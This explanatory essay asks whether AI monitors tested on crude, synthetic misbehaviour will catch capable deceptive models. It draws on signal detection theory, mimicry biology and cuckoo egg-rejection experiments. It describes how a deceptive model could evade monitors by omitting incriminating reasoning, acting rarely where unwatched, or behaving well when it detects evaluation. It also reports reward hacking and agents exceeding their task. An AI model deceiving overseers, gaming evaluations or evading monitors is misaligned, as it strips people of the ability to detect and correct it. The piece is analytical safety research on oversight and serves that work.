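# Whether AI monitors tested on clumsy adversaries will hold against capable ones

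## How monitors are tested, and what a good score leaves open

An AI monitor is a system that reads an AI model's actions, written reasoning or internal activity and flags suspected misbehaviour. Developers mostly use monitors on agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks on their own by writing and running code, browsing the internet and operating other software. The monitor is usually a second language model with instructions about what to look for, though a much smaller program can do part of the job. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in its *Technical primer* (2026), effective monitoring can detect plain mistakes, attempted unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved.

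AI companies, outside organisations and governments all use monitors, in training and testing as well as in deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls monitors the main oversight of the agents that developers run inside their own companies. Developers rely on monitors because they cannot yet guarantee that their models will behave as intended, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) supports this point with recent incidents. In one of them, which AISI reported in August 2026, agents in one of the institute's own cybersecurity tests took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*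 (2026) lists real-time monitoring among the changes AISI made afterwards.

Developers test a monitor by running it on examples of misbehaviour, most of which are crude. A person scripted them, a model produced them on instruction, or they came from a model too weak to hide much. A good score on these examples is evidence that the monitor can catch clumsy deception, but it may do much worse against a model that is good at looking harmless.

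### What a monitor reads, and what follows a flag

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes four things an overseer can examine: a model's external actions, its chain of thought, its internal activations, and the messages it exchanges with other AI systems.

Actions are the commands, tool calls and outputs through which an agent affects the world. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind that overview, treats action-only monitoring as a minimum, useful for tasks where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. A command to delete a company's backups looks bad whatever the reason behind it, but a subtly wrong line in a long statistical analysis looks like an honest mistake, and the action alone may never show whether it was one.

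The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers or acts, and it can show what the model plans as well as what it does. In an early demonstration from March 2025, OpenAI used a simple prompt to have its model GPT-4o monitor the reasoning of a newer model during the newer model's training. GPT-4o flagged cases of reward hacking, in which the newer model exploited loopholes in coding tasks to collect its reward. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later and broader set of tests, found that monitors that can read the chain of thought outperform monitors that see only actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at several AI companies and institutes, recommends investing in the method but acknowledges that it misses some misbehaviour.

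Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. People can't read them directly, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score. They collect activations while the model processes text that someone has labelled deceptive or honest. In the simplest case, they then find the weighted sum of those numbers that best separates the two groups. Running a probe takes little extra compute, because the model already computes the activations. Google has added probes to production deployments of its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

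A flag has an effect only if something acts on it, such as an automatic safeguard or a human reviewer. The safeguards AISI mentions are blocking a suspicious output, rolling back its effects, and resampling, which means discarding the output and drawing another from the model. Blocking requires a monitor that keeps pace with the agent. Other monitors read sessions after they end, so they can discover damage but not prevent it. OpenAI's system for its internal coding agents worked this way in March 2026, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a stack that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and, last, people. The usual reason for such a stack is to save resources, since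 the first layer takes little compute and can check everything, passing on only what looks suspicious. But a deceptive agent that gets past the first layer may never be examined by the more careful ones.

### Where the test misbehaviour comes from

To test a monitor, a developer needs examples of both harmless and harmful behavior. Ordinary work supplies the harmless examples, but there are no real harmful ones before deployment. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) explains that developers therefore fall back on synthetic attacks, which are fabricated records of an agent causing harm.

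The simplest tests use scripts, in which a person or a language model writes out a session where an agent does something bad. The label is worthless unless everyone agrees that the transcript shows misbehaviour, and whatever makes the misbehaviour obvious to a human judge will tend to make it obvious to the monitor too. The author also loses nothing if the monitor catches the fictional agent, so has no reason to make the misbehaviour subtle unless the test's designers add one.

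Researchers can instead tell a live model to misbehave. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that this produces the strategic deception that worries them, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. Language models normally act as honest assistants, and researchers have found it hard to get them out of that role, so they often use a fictional scenario that encourages deceit. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model in such a scenario is trying to mislead somebody or playing a character on request, without trying to change what anyone believes. They also point out that a prompt sometimes appears to change what the model takes to be true. When that happens, a statement that contradicts the model's answers elsewhere is sincere in its context.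 A monitor that scores well on cases like these may have learned to recognise play-acting, or a certain style of prompt.

A model trained to misbehave needs no instructions to do so. Smith and colleagues discuss the models that Hubinger and others built in 2024, which behave badly only when a particular trigger phrase appears, and ask whether this is strategic deception or a conditioned reflex. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player expects the opponent to believe. One can tell the two apart by watching whether the behaviour changes when the target becomes sceptical, since only a bluffer would adjust. Misbehaviour that appears on cue, in much the same way whoever is watching,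 is easy for a detector to catch. Not all trained misbehaviour is so simple. One model they discuss learned during training to get forbidden information past a monitor, and they cannot tell without further work whether it did so by strategy or by reflex.

Incidents from real use avoid this artificiality, but any collection of them is biased because it includes only misbehaviour that somebody noticed. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI found that its monitor had caught every case that employees reported. This is reassuring only to the extent that busy employees are likely to notice misbehaviour. The monitor also raised no alerts at the highest severity across tens of millions of sessions, which could mean either that nothing that severe happened or that the monitor missed it.

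Another reason for doubt is that many experiments use weak models. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The arguments came from models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are small next to the leading systems. Within that range, accuracy rose with size, from chance for the smallest models to 70–80% above 7 billion parameters, and it passed 90% only for versions trained to reason at length. A bigger model is therefore not necessarily harder to monitor. Detection depends on how much deceptive behaviour differs from harmless behaviour on the features the detector uses. A deceiver is clumsy if that difference is large and capable if it is small, so the same model could be clumsy against one monitor and capable against another.

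Some tests try to produce a capable deceiver. A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around an AI model would hold if the model tried to defeat them, whatever its actual inclinations. A red team, which can be made up of people, AI models or both, plays the adversary. AISI has such a team, and *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* describes its early work on the internal monitors of leading AI companies. The result of a control evaluation depends heavily on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability at a task, in this case playing the adversary. If elicitation is poor, even a strong model plays the adversary badly, and the monitor scores well as a result.

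### Thresholds, separation and AUROC

Most monitors return a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the monitor flags a case. The miss rate is the share of deceivers that the monitor lets through, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

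Two other measures don't depend on any one threshold. Separation, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average scores of deceptive and harmless cases, in standard deviations. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen deceptive case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

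Suppose that the scores of harmless cases follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Clumsy misbehaviour has the same spread around an average of 3, and capable misbehaviour the same spread around an average of 1, so that d′ is 3 for the clumsy cases and 1 for the capable ones. The developer will accept false alarms on 1% of harmless cases. In a bell curve, 1% of the scores lie more than about 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so the threshold goes at 2.33. The clumsy average sits 0.67 above that line, and about 75% of clumsy cases clear it. The capable average sits 1.33 below it, and only about 9% of capable cases do. In general, with t for the threshold and Φ(x) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x,

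share caught = Φ(d′ − t).

The AUROC follows from a similar step. Take one deceptive and one harmless case at random and subtract the second score from the first. The difference also follows a bell curve, with an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2 (the two variances, 1 and 1, add up). The monitor has ranked the pair correctly whenever the difference is above zero, which gives

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2).

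| Misbehaviour | Separation (d′) | Caught at 1% false alarms | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 3 | 75% | 25% | 98% |
| Capable | 1 | 9% | 91% | 76% |

An AUROC of 76% does not look like a disaster, and yet the monitor behind it misses ten capable deceivers for every one it catches. The reason is that AUROC takes in every possible threshold, including many that no developer could live with. To catch 75% of the capable cases, the developer would have to lower the threshold to about 0.33, and 37% of harmless cases would then trip it. Over 10,000 harmless sessions that comes to some 3,700 false alarms instead of 100. (The best place for the threshold also depends on how rare deceivers are and on what each kind of error costs.)

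Real scores seldom follow bell curves, and departures from the curve matter most in the tail, where a strict threshold sits, so a working monitor is unlikely to produce these exact figures. But the monitor, its threshold and the harmless traffic are the same in both rows of the table. A developer who had tested only on clumsy cases would have correctly reported an AUROC of 98%.

### Three ways to be capable

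In the worked example, the capable deceiver does the same kind of thing as the clumsy one but less conspicuously, so it is closer to harmless behaviour on the same features. This is the mildest of the possibilities because the monitor already uses relevant features. A more precise version of the same monitor would help. A lower threshold would also help, but it would flag more harmless behaviour.

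A deceiver can also leave other traces. Suppose that a monitor relies entirely on incriminating statements in the chain of thought, and that a model misbehaves without writing any. The model averages 0 on the monitor's scale, the same as harmless work. The monitor catches it 1% of the time, which is the false alarm rate, and the AUROC is 50%. Tuning this monitor would not help, but one that reads the model's actions or activations might still detect the misbehaviour easily. The problem could become widespread if future models reason in an internal state that people cannot read as text, a possibility on which the experts AISI interviewed disagreed. Overseers would then lose one of their best sources of evidence.

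Finally, a deceiver can choose when to act. Its attempts may be as conspicuous as any clumsy deceiver's, but it makes few of them, and makes them where it expects to escape notice. In the earlier example, the monitor catches 75% of clumsy attempts. If attempts are independent, a deceiver that makes ten of them has about a one-in-a-million chance (0.25^10) of escaping notice every time, while a deceiver that makes only one has a 25% chance against the same monitor.

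Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies deception by AI models, warns that a model with both this awareness and a capacity for deception may try to look benign under evaluation and behave differently once deployed. Taylor and colleagues call this practice evaluation gaming and report that it already threatens the validity of some audits. If a model behaves well throughout a test, the test collects no examples of its misbehaviour, so the monitor's miss rate covers only deceptive models that did not notice, or did not care, that they were being tested.

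### What it would take for success to carry over

Transfer is how well a monitor's success against weak deceivers predicts its success against strong ones. For a given monitor with a fixed threshold, under what conditions does the miss rate on weak deceivers narrow down the miss rate on strong deceivers at the same false alarm rate?

A test on clumsy cases measures d′ for clumsy cases, but protection depends on d′ for capable ones, and inferring one from the other requires knowing how the two kinds of behaviour are related. Suppose the developer in the example improves the monitor until clumsy cases average 4 instead of 3, which raises the share of them caught from 75% to 95%. The test result would be the same whether or not the monitor got better at catching capable cases. If the improvement stretches the whole scale, capable cases move in proportion from 1 to 1.33, and the share of them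 caught rises from 9% to about 16%. If the improvement comes from a feature that only clumsy deceivers display, the share of capable cases caught stays at 9%.

From tests on clumsy deceivers, a developer might be able to predict which monitor will do better against capable ones, but not how often it will miss them. The developer could then choose between monitors, but would need much more evidence to decide whether a powerful model is safe to deploy under the better one's supervision.

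Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple deception may generalise to complex deception, since learning from simple settings has worked in many other areas of machine learning. But they argue that nobody can check this without reliably labelled examples of complex deception, which they argue are lacking. They add that a detector might respond perfectly to strategic deception but fail on reflexive deception, in which case a poor score on clumsy cases would also be misleading. Meanwhile, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI models easy to monitor are weakening.

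Outside AI, there are labelled examples of both clumsy and capable deceivers. Cuckoo eggs range from poor to nearly perfect copies of their hosts' eggs, predators meet good and bad imitations of dangerous prey, and some people lie much better than others. Researchers can grade these deceivers independently of the detector, then count how many of each grade get past it.

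## What mimicry theory predicts about detectors and deceivers

Mimicry is the evolved resemblance of one organism to something else, usually another organism. Biologists have studied it since 1862, when Henry Walter Bates described Amazonian butterflies that look like unrelated, distasteful species, and they have found mimics ranging from poor to very close. Mimicry theory predicts how strict a detector should be, given how common deceivers are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. It also predicts how closely a deceiver should come to resemble what it copies, given how strict the detector is. Whether a detector's success against poor copies transfers to better ones depends on both, because the detector may gain little by continuing to discriminate once the copies improve.

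### Mimics, originals and dupes

The mimic is the imitator, the original is whatever it imitates, and the dupe is the animal that the resemblance misleads. (Biologists usually call the original the "model", which is easy to confuse with a mathematical model.) *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* traces this deception to information asymmetry, because the dupe has to act on incomplete information about what it has encountered.

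In Batesian mimicry, a harmless animal resembles a harmful one, so predators leave it alone. Hoverflies that look like wasps are the usual example. In aggressive mimicry, the mimic does the harm. *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males* describes how females of some North American fireflies answer the flashes of males of other species, then try to catch and eat the males that approach. Brood parasites, such as cuckoos and cowbirds, lay their eggs in the nests of other species, called hosts, which then raise the chicks. When a parasite's egg mimics the host's, the host is both the animal being deceived and the one laying the eggs being copied, so over generations host species can change both how they judge eggs and what their own eggs look like.

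A host makes a miss when it keeps a parasite's egg and a false alarm when it throws out one of its own. *Phenotypic plasticity in Reed Warbler defence against brood parasitism* explains that reed warblers have difficulty avoiding both errors because their eggs vary in appearance even within a clutch. If their rule is too strict they lose their own eggs, and if it is too lax they may accept any cuckoo egg. A predator choosing between hoverflies and wasps makes a miss when it passes up a hoverfly it could have eaten, and a false alarm when it attacks a wasp and gets stung. The miss is usually the worse mistake for the host, while the false alarm is usually worse for the predator.

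### How strict a detector should be

Signal detection theory began as a way to separate messages from noise in communication systems. Smyth, Pearce and Oaten (1975), in *Batesian mimicry and signal detection theory*, applied it to mimicry. Mimics overlap in appearance with the species they copy, so a predator can reduce its misses only by accepting more false alarms.

The best compromise follows from comparing two expected losses. Let p be the share of mimics among the items that the dupe meets, and take some particular appearance x. If the dupe accepts items that look like x, it loses p × (probability that a mimic looks like x) × (cost of a miss). If it rejects them, it loses (1 − p) × (probability that an original looks like x) × (cost of a false alarm). Dividing one by the other gives the rule. The dupe should reject when

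likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss),

where the likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the appearance is for a mimic than for an original.

Suppose a host loses one egg to a false alarm and a brood of four to a miss. If 20% of the eggs it inspects are parasitic, the required ratio is (0.8 / 0.2) × (1 / 4) = 1, and the host should throw out any egg that looks more like a parasite's than like its own. If only 2% are parasitic, the ratio rises to (0.98 / 0.02) × (1 / 4) = 12.25, so the host may do better to keep an egg that it should reject when parasitism is more common.

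To calculate rejection rates, we can assume that scores are normally distributed with equal spread, as in the earlier example of monitor scores. Originals average 0 and mimics average d′, so d′ is the separation between them. The likelihood ratio at score x is then exp(d′x − d′²/2). Setting this equal to the required ratio R gives the best threshold, t = d′/2 + ln(R)/d′.

| Share of mimics | Required ratio | Quality of mimic | Best threshold | Mimics rejected | Originals rejected |
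|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | Crude (d′ = 3) | 1.50 | 93% | 7% |
| 20% | 1 | Good (d′ = 1) | 0.50 | 69% | 31% |
| 2% | 12.25 | Crude (d′ = 3) | 2.34 | 75% | 1% |
| 2% | 12.25 | Good (d′ = 1) | 3.01 | 2% | 0.1% |

When mimics are common, the host still catches most of the good ones, but it also throws out nearly a third of its own eggs. When mimics are rare, it catches three-quarters of the crude ones and almost none of the good ones. The host's eyesight is no worse in the last row, but discriminating there gains it almost nothing. A host that accepted every egg would lose 0.08 eggs per egg inspected (2% of 4). The best threshold cuts that loss to about 0.03 against crude mimics, but only to 0.0795 against good ones.

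A host that kept using the threshold suited to crude mimics would catch 9% of the good mimics, but its false alarms would raise its total loss to about 0.082, slightly more than if it had never inspected an egg.

Predators should attack good mimics even less often when a sting is worse for them than a missed meal. If a sting is four times as bad, the required ratio at 20% mimics is 16, and the predator should attack about 72% of crude mimics but only 1% of good ones.

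In 1989 the biologist Kern Reeve modelled how natural selection should set such thresholds in a range of social situations. In his acceptance threshold models, an animal accepts individuals that differ from what it expects by less than a certain amount and rejects the rest. The best threshold depends on how often the animal meets each kind of individual and on the consequences of accepting or rejecting them. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020), which Reeve co-wrote, reviews 361 papers that cited this work. Only 45 had derived a hypothesis directly from the models. Of these, about 80% reported results that matched the predictions, 9% reported results that did not, and the rest reported partial agreement. For example, honeybees let in more bees from other colonies when nectar is plentiful and robbery does them less harm. This is decent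 support for the idea that thresholds move, although most of the tests concerned only one of Reeve's six models, and researchers who build a study on a theory may be more likely to publish results that agree with it.

The review reports that brown-and-yellow marshbirds reject good copies of their eggs more often when crude cowbird eggs are also present. This fits the threshold rule, because a crude egg is good evidence that parasites are about, so the host should raise its estimate of p. Xu, Servedio and colleagues (2023), in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry*, found a similar effect of recent experience in American robins. They put either a cowbird-like or a robin-like artificial egg in each nest, then replaced it a day later with a deep blue one, which robins reject about half the time. Robins that had seen the cowbird-like egg rejected the blue egg in 18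 of 23 nests, compared with 9 of 20 for those that had seen the robin-like egg. A test that mixes crude deceivers with good ones may therefore overstate how well a detector would catch the good ones if they came alone.

### Why many mimics remain poor copies

Many mimics are plainly imperfect. Kikuchi and Pfennig, in *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection*, treat this as a challenge to mimicry theory, because if dupes lose whenever they miss a mimic, one might expect them to keep discriminating until only perfect copies survive.

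The threshold rule partly explains why mimics can remain imperfect. At 2% mimics, a mimic that improves from d′ = 3 to d′ = 2 cuts its chance of rejection from 75% to 40%, and a further step to d′ = 1 cuts it to 2%. Even a perfect copy could gain only two more percentage points, so selection on the mimic almost disappears while a visible difference remains. Selection can strengthen again as successful mimics multiply, because dupes then do better with a stricter threshold. At 20% mimics, a mimic with d′ = 1 is rejected 69% of the time and has much to gain from improving.

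A closer resemblance can also harm a mimic more than it helps. A spider with a narrow, ant-like body may have less room for eggs, for example. A mimic also usually has more than one kind of observer. Looking like an ant may put off predators that avoid ants but attract predators that eat them, and two predators with different eyesight may respond to different features of the same disguise. The best overall appearance is then a compromise, which can look like a poor copy to any one observer, including a biologist.

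Another explanation, the information limitation hypothesis, is that dupes have had too little chance to learn about mimics. A predator that has had a bad experience with ants may avoid everything that looks remotely like an ant, and so never discover that some of these animals are edible. McLean and Herberstein (2021), in *Mimicry in motion and morphology*, tested this hypothesis on Australian spiders and insects that mimic ants. They recorded the animals' walking paths and body outlines and trained a statistical classifier to tell ants from prey. They trained one version on ants, mimics and ordinary prey, and another without the mimics, to match a predator that never risks attacking anything that looks like an ant.

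From side-view outlines, the fully trained classifier recognised all 128 mimics as prey, the other classifier recognised 117 (91%), and neither mistook any ants for prey. From walking paths, full training raised the share of mimics recognised from 56% to 74%, but it also raised the share of real ants mistaken for prey from 3% to 47%. A predator with those results would attack more mimics and more ants, which is closer to a lower threshold than to better discrimination. McLean and Herberstein also simulated predators that learned only from the animals they attacked. These predators came to attack more than 70% of mimics when mimics made up a third of all prey, but only 58% of equally good mimics when they made up a twentieth.

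The study found no sign that a good imitation of an ant's walk made up for a poor imitation of its shape, or that imitating one hindered imitating the other. It had both measurements for only 15 species, so it could easily have missed a weak trade-off.

### Life, dinner and rare enemies

In a biological arms race, each side's improvement creates selection for improvement on the other. Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), proposed the life-dinner principle as one reason a side might get ahead. A rabbit that loses a chase with a fox loses its life, but a fox that loses only misses a meal and may still breed. All else being equal, selection should be stronger on rabbits, so rabbits should stay ahead.

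Selection often acts more strongly on one side than the other. Dawkins later pointed to the rare-enemy effect: if foxes are scarce, most rabbits will die of something else, so running faster will help them little. Brood parasitism shows the same imbalance, because all of a cuckoo's ancestors got past a host, while many hosts descend from birds that never met a cuckoo.

McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put the two principles into one mathematical model. They measured selection by how much longer an animal would live if it did slightly better in encounters. Let a be the number of attacks each predator makes per unit of time, s the share that succeed, and b a predator's sensitivity to starvation. Selection is stronger on prey than on predators when

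b < (a × s)² × (number of predators / number of prey) × (predators' baseline death rate / prey's baseline death rate),

where the baseline death rates cover deaths from causes other than failed escapes or failed hunts. The life-dinner principle is on the left side, since a low b means that a predator can afford to miss many dinners. The rare-enemy effect is in the ratio of numbers. With one attack per unit of time, half of attacks successful and equal baseline death rates, b has to be below 0.25 if predators and prey are equally numerous, and below 0.025 if there are ten prey for each predator. Prey usually outnumber their predators, often by a lot, so the life-dinner principle is easy to override.

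In a second model, each side has normally distributed running speeds, and the faster animal wins. The predators' share of wins is Φ(D/√2), where D is their lead in average speed, measured in standard deviations. The same formula links separation to AUROC. A small gain in speed matters most when the two sides are level. Its effect falls in proportion to exp(−D²/4), so it is about a tenth as large when one side leads by three standard deviations. This holds for both sides, so prey that are much slower than their predators also gain almost nothing from a small increase in speed.

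McLean and colleagues suggest that relative numbers should also matter in parasitism and mimicry. If so, rarity helps deceivers by raising the evidence that dupes should demand before rejecting anything, and by weakening selection on dupes to get better at telling deceivers from the real thing.

### Where an arms race can lead

Dawkins and Krebs listed several ways an arms race can end: one side may drive the other extinct, one or both may settle at an optimum, or the race may cycle. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) sorts continuing races by the kind of selection involved. For a detector, the important differences are between escalation on a single trait, escape through diversification, an endless chase, and one side giving up a defence, because these have quite different consequences for transfer from clumsy adversaries to capable ones.

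In an escalation, the outcome depends on which side has more of some trait. Weevils use their long snouts to bore through the thick walls of camellia fruits, and a weevil succeeds if its snout is long enough to get through. If detection works like this, deceivers can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. A detector that catches the hard ones will also catch the easy ones, but if it has only been tested on easy ones, we don't know how hard a deceiver it can catch.

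Xu and colleagues modelled this kind of escalation between a host and a cowbird. Each host compares the two largest eggs in its nest and becomes more likely to discard the larger one as the difference grows (size stands in for any visible trait). A host that has discarded an egg is stricter with its next clutch. In the model, the more hosts learned, the stricter their inherited thresholds became and the more closely cowbird eggs came to resemble theirs, so learning did not replace inherited discrimination. Because both sides improve, the share of parasitic eggs that a host rejects need not change much. In the running model, too, the predators' success rate often settles at a constant value while both species keep getting faster. A steady record against current opponents is therefore compatible with almost any level of skill and gives no assurance about an opponent from later in the race.

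Hosts can also defend themselves by laying eggs that vary from female to female. If each female's eggs carry their own signature, a mark that is constant within her clutch but different from other females' marks, then a parasite's egg that matches one clutch will match most others poorly. Better copying helps the parasite little unless it can also choose the right nest, so a host's success against crude copies should carry over well to careful ones. Variety protects hosts less under what Brockhurst and colleagues call fluctuating dynamics, where parasites adapt to whichever type of host is common and rare types have the advantage until they become common. A defender's success then depends on whether its type matches the attacker's, so resistance to one attacker is weak evidence of resistance to another.

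In a chase, the mimic evolves towards the original and the original evolves away. In Franks, Ruxton and Sherratt's coevolutionary model of Batesian mimicry, unprofitable prey evolved ways to distinguish themselves from profitable prey. Dixit, Lund and colleagues looked for the same tendency in Zambia in *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* (2023). The cuckoo finch lays its eggs there in the nests of a small warbler, the tawny-flanked prinia. Cuckoo finch eggs have simpler markings than prinia eggs, and prinias use the difference to reject them. The researchers measured the complexity of the markings on 162 parasite eggs and 414 host eggs laid between 1970 and 2020. Complexity increased at a similar rate in both species. A classifier using only complexity assigned 72% of the older eggs and 70% of the recent ones to the right species, which is no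 detectable change.

The study is correlational and its margins of error would hide a modest improvement in the copies, but it considered predation and climate as alternative causes and found both unlikely. On transfer, the old figure would have predicted the recent one very well, but only because the prinias' eggs had changed too. If those eggs had not changed, the change in the parasites' eggs would have narrowed the gap. *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions* notes a corresponding risk for the mimic, because a precise match protects an animal better but leaves it vulnerable if what it copies changes.

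Finally, one side may give up a defence, or never acquire it. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* describes hosts of several South African cuckoos that accept eggs that look nothing like their own. The evolutionary lag hypothesis is that these hosts have not had time to evolve a response, so they should eventually start rejecting the eggs. The equilibrium hypothesis is that rejection would do them more harm than good, so they should start only if parasites become more common or mistakes become less harmful.

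Dawkins and Krebs raised the related puzzle of why cuckoo hosts are very good at detecting cuckoo eggs but very bad at detecting cuckoo chicks. Sheehan and Reeve (2020), in *Evolutionarily stable investments in recognition systems explain patterns of discrimination failure*, look for the answer in how much an animal gains by investing in recognition. The same trade-off affects male insects that fall for false sexual signals, such as those of some flowers, because a male that became too choosy could miss real females. *Sexual deception* (2014) models how trade-offs shape the evolutionary race between such deceivers and those they deceive.

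Transfer is worst here because the change can be abrupt. In the worked example, the share of mimics the detector caught fell from 75% to 2% as the mimics improved, because telling them apart no longer benefited the detector. In *From Cues to Signals*, a simulation of evolving predators and prey, predators never learned to tell poisonous prey from safe prey when the poison was weak, and always did when it was strong. With mimics present, the poison had to be stronger for predators to learn the difference, but mimics did not make predators ignore the warning once it was established.

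An arms race can also shift from one pattern to another. Brockhurst and colleagues report that the race between bacteria and viruses in a long experiment began as escalation and later became fluctuation, apparently because resistance had increasingly reduced the bacteria's fitness. In *Coevolution of exploiter specialization and victim mimicry can be cyclic and saltational*, simulated attackers split into generalists and specialists, and the system then settled into a repeating cycle. A detector's record at one stage could therefore be a poor predictor of its performance at the next, even if neither side's abilities had declined.

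### When detectors check more than one thing

Real dupes often check several features, and a mimic may copy one and neglect the rest, which the single scale of mimic quality used so far leaves out. *A sheep in wolf's clothing* (2019), published in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B*, presents a mathematical model of the mimicry of cues, which are features that others rely on for information. Dupes can respond by ignoring the cue or by evolving a way to detect the fakes, and detection can set off an arms race.

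In the 2018 thesis *A sheep in wolf's clothing*, Zareyan calls a deception deep if it spans several signals and cues that fit together. Deep deception demands more of the deceiver. In Zareyan's model, deception became deeper as dupes checked more signals, as errors harmed dupes more, and as deceivers gained more from success. Deep deceivers were most frequent when errors did dupes great harm and shallow deceivers took little effort to detect.

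A dupe that easily removes shallow mimics thus helps deep ones spread. It may be relying entirely on a feature that deep mimics copy and shallow ones don't. If so, its success against shallow mimics is no evidence of how well it will do against deep ones.

### What the predictions take for granted

The rejection rates in the worked example depend on the scores of originals and mimics having equal spread. If originals vary more than mimics, as prinia eggs do compared with cuckoo finch eggs, an extreme score can point to an original, and a single threshold is no longer the best rule. The calculation also assumes that the dupe acts as if it knew p and both costs. Natural selection can bring a population close to this behavior over many generations in a stable environment, and learning can help, but a predator that avoids everything ant-like will not find out how many mimics it passes by.

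Reeve's models leave out deceivers that interfere with the detector itself. Scharf and colleagues report that paper wasps whose colonies contained a parasitic wasp species accepted more strangers and rejected more nest-mates. A change of threshold would have reduced one kind of error while increasing the other, so the wasps had become worse at telling nest-mates from strangers. Scharf and colleagues suspect that the parasites manipulated them.

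The arms-race models are simplified too. McLean and colleagues assumed that speed had no drawbacks for their runners, kept populations constant and included only one species on each side. In nature, drawbacks may stop a race that would otherwise go on forever, and a second predator may favour a different defence.

The explanations of imperfect mimicry depend on limits of natural selection that don't apply to every deceiver. Natural selection can improve a copy only through variants that are already beneficial, so it stalls where the next small improvement brings no benefit, even if a large one would bring a great deal. It also takes generations to respond when the dupe becomes more discriminating, whereas a human liar can change the story mid-sentence after noticing that a listener has become suspicious.

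## Cuckoo hosts tested with crude and with good copies of their eggs

To test how well a bird can tell foreign eggs from its own, researchers put a foreign egg in its nest and check the nest over the following days. Some use real eggs from another nest or another species. Others make models from resin, clay or plaster and paint them to resemble the host's eggs more or less closely. The egg counts as rejected if it is gone after about six days or if the parents have buried it or deserted the nest, and as accepted if they are still incubating it. Because researchers choose how good each copy is, they can compare how often a host rejects crude copies with how often it rejects good ones.

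### Reed warblers at Wicken Fen

The essay *The past, present and future of ‘cuckoos versus reed warblers’* credits Davies and Brooke's experiments on reed warblers, published in 1988, with opening a new era in research on brood parasites. They worked at Wicken Fen, a wetland in eastern England where common cuckoos laid in 24% of reed warbler nests in 1985. Each nest they tested received one resin egg of the same size and weight as a cuckoo's. The crude copies imitated eggs that cuckoos lay in the nests of other hosts. Some were plain pale blue, as for redstarts, and others were pale grey with light brown speckles, as for pied wagtails. The good copies were pale green with heavy green spots, like the eggs of cuckoos that specialise in reed warblers.

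*Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses* (Thorogood and Davies, 2013) reports that in 1985 and 1986 reed warblers rejected 31 of 42 crude copies (74%) and 1 of 25 good ones (4%), a rate that could not be predicted from the crude copies alone.

At some nests the researchers showed the hosts a model of an adult cuckoo for five minutes before adding a good copy. These hosts rejected 9 of 23 copies (39%), compared with 4% without the model. The eggs were of the same type, so seeing a cuckoo probably made the birds readier to act on a small difference, but not necessarily better at judging eggs. A more suspicious bird should also throw out more of its own eggs. Even in ordinary tests, 8 of 17 ejections in those years also broke or removed at least one of the host's eggs.

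Cuckoos then declined, and by 2012 they laid in only 1% of the nests at Wicken Fen. Reed warblers rejected the same types of crude copy in 32 of 126 nests (25%) in 1997 and in 11 of 59 (19%) in 2012. They rejected good copies in 6 of 39 nests (15%) and 3 of 26 (12%), rates not detectably different from the 4% of the 1980s. The good copies also serve as a control, because parents sometimes desert a nest for unrelated reasons. The gap between crude and good copies shrank from 70 percentage points in the 1980s to 7 in 2012, so by then few hosts can have been rejecting eggs because of how they looked. Showing the hosts a cuckoo first no longer made a difference either.

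Thorogood and Davies think that individual reed warblers adjust their defences to the local risk, as the threshold rule predicts when parasites become rare. If so, the birds of 2012 may have been as able as those of 1985 to tell the copies from their own eggs, but had less reason to reject them. A rejection rate depends on both a host's ability to spot a copy and its willingness to reject it, so the rate can fall sharply even if the copies don't improve.

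The ranking of hosts may carry over better from crude copies to good ones. *Continuous Variation Rather than Specialization in the Egg Phenotypes of Cuckoos* reports tests on reed warblers and great reed warblers that breed at the same site. The crude copies were real eggs of the host species painted plain brown or blue. Great reed warblers rejected 93% of these and reed warblers 62%. The good copies were unpainted eggs from other nests of the same species, and the rates fell to 14% and 4%. Great reed warblers were stricter with both kinds of egg, but they rejected only six good copies and reed warblers rejected one, so the second difference could easily be chance.

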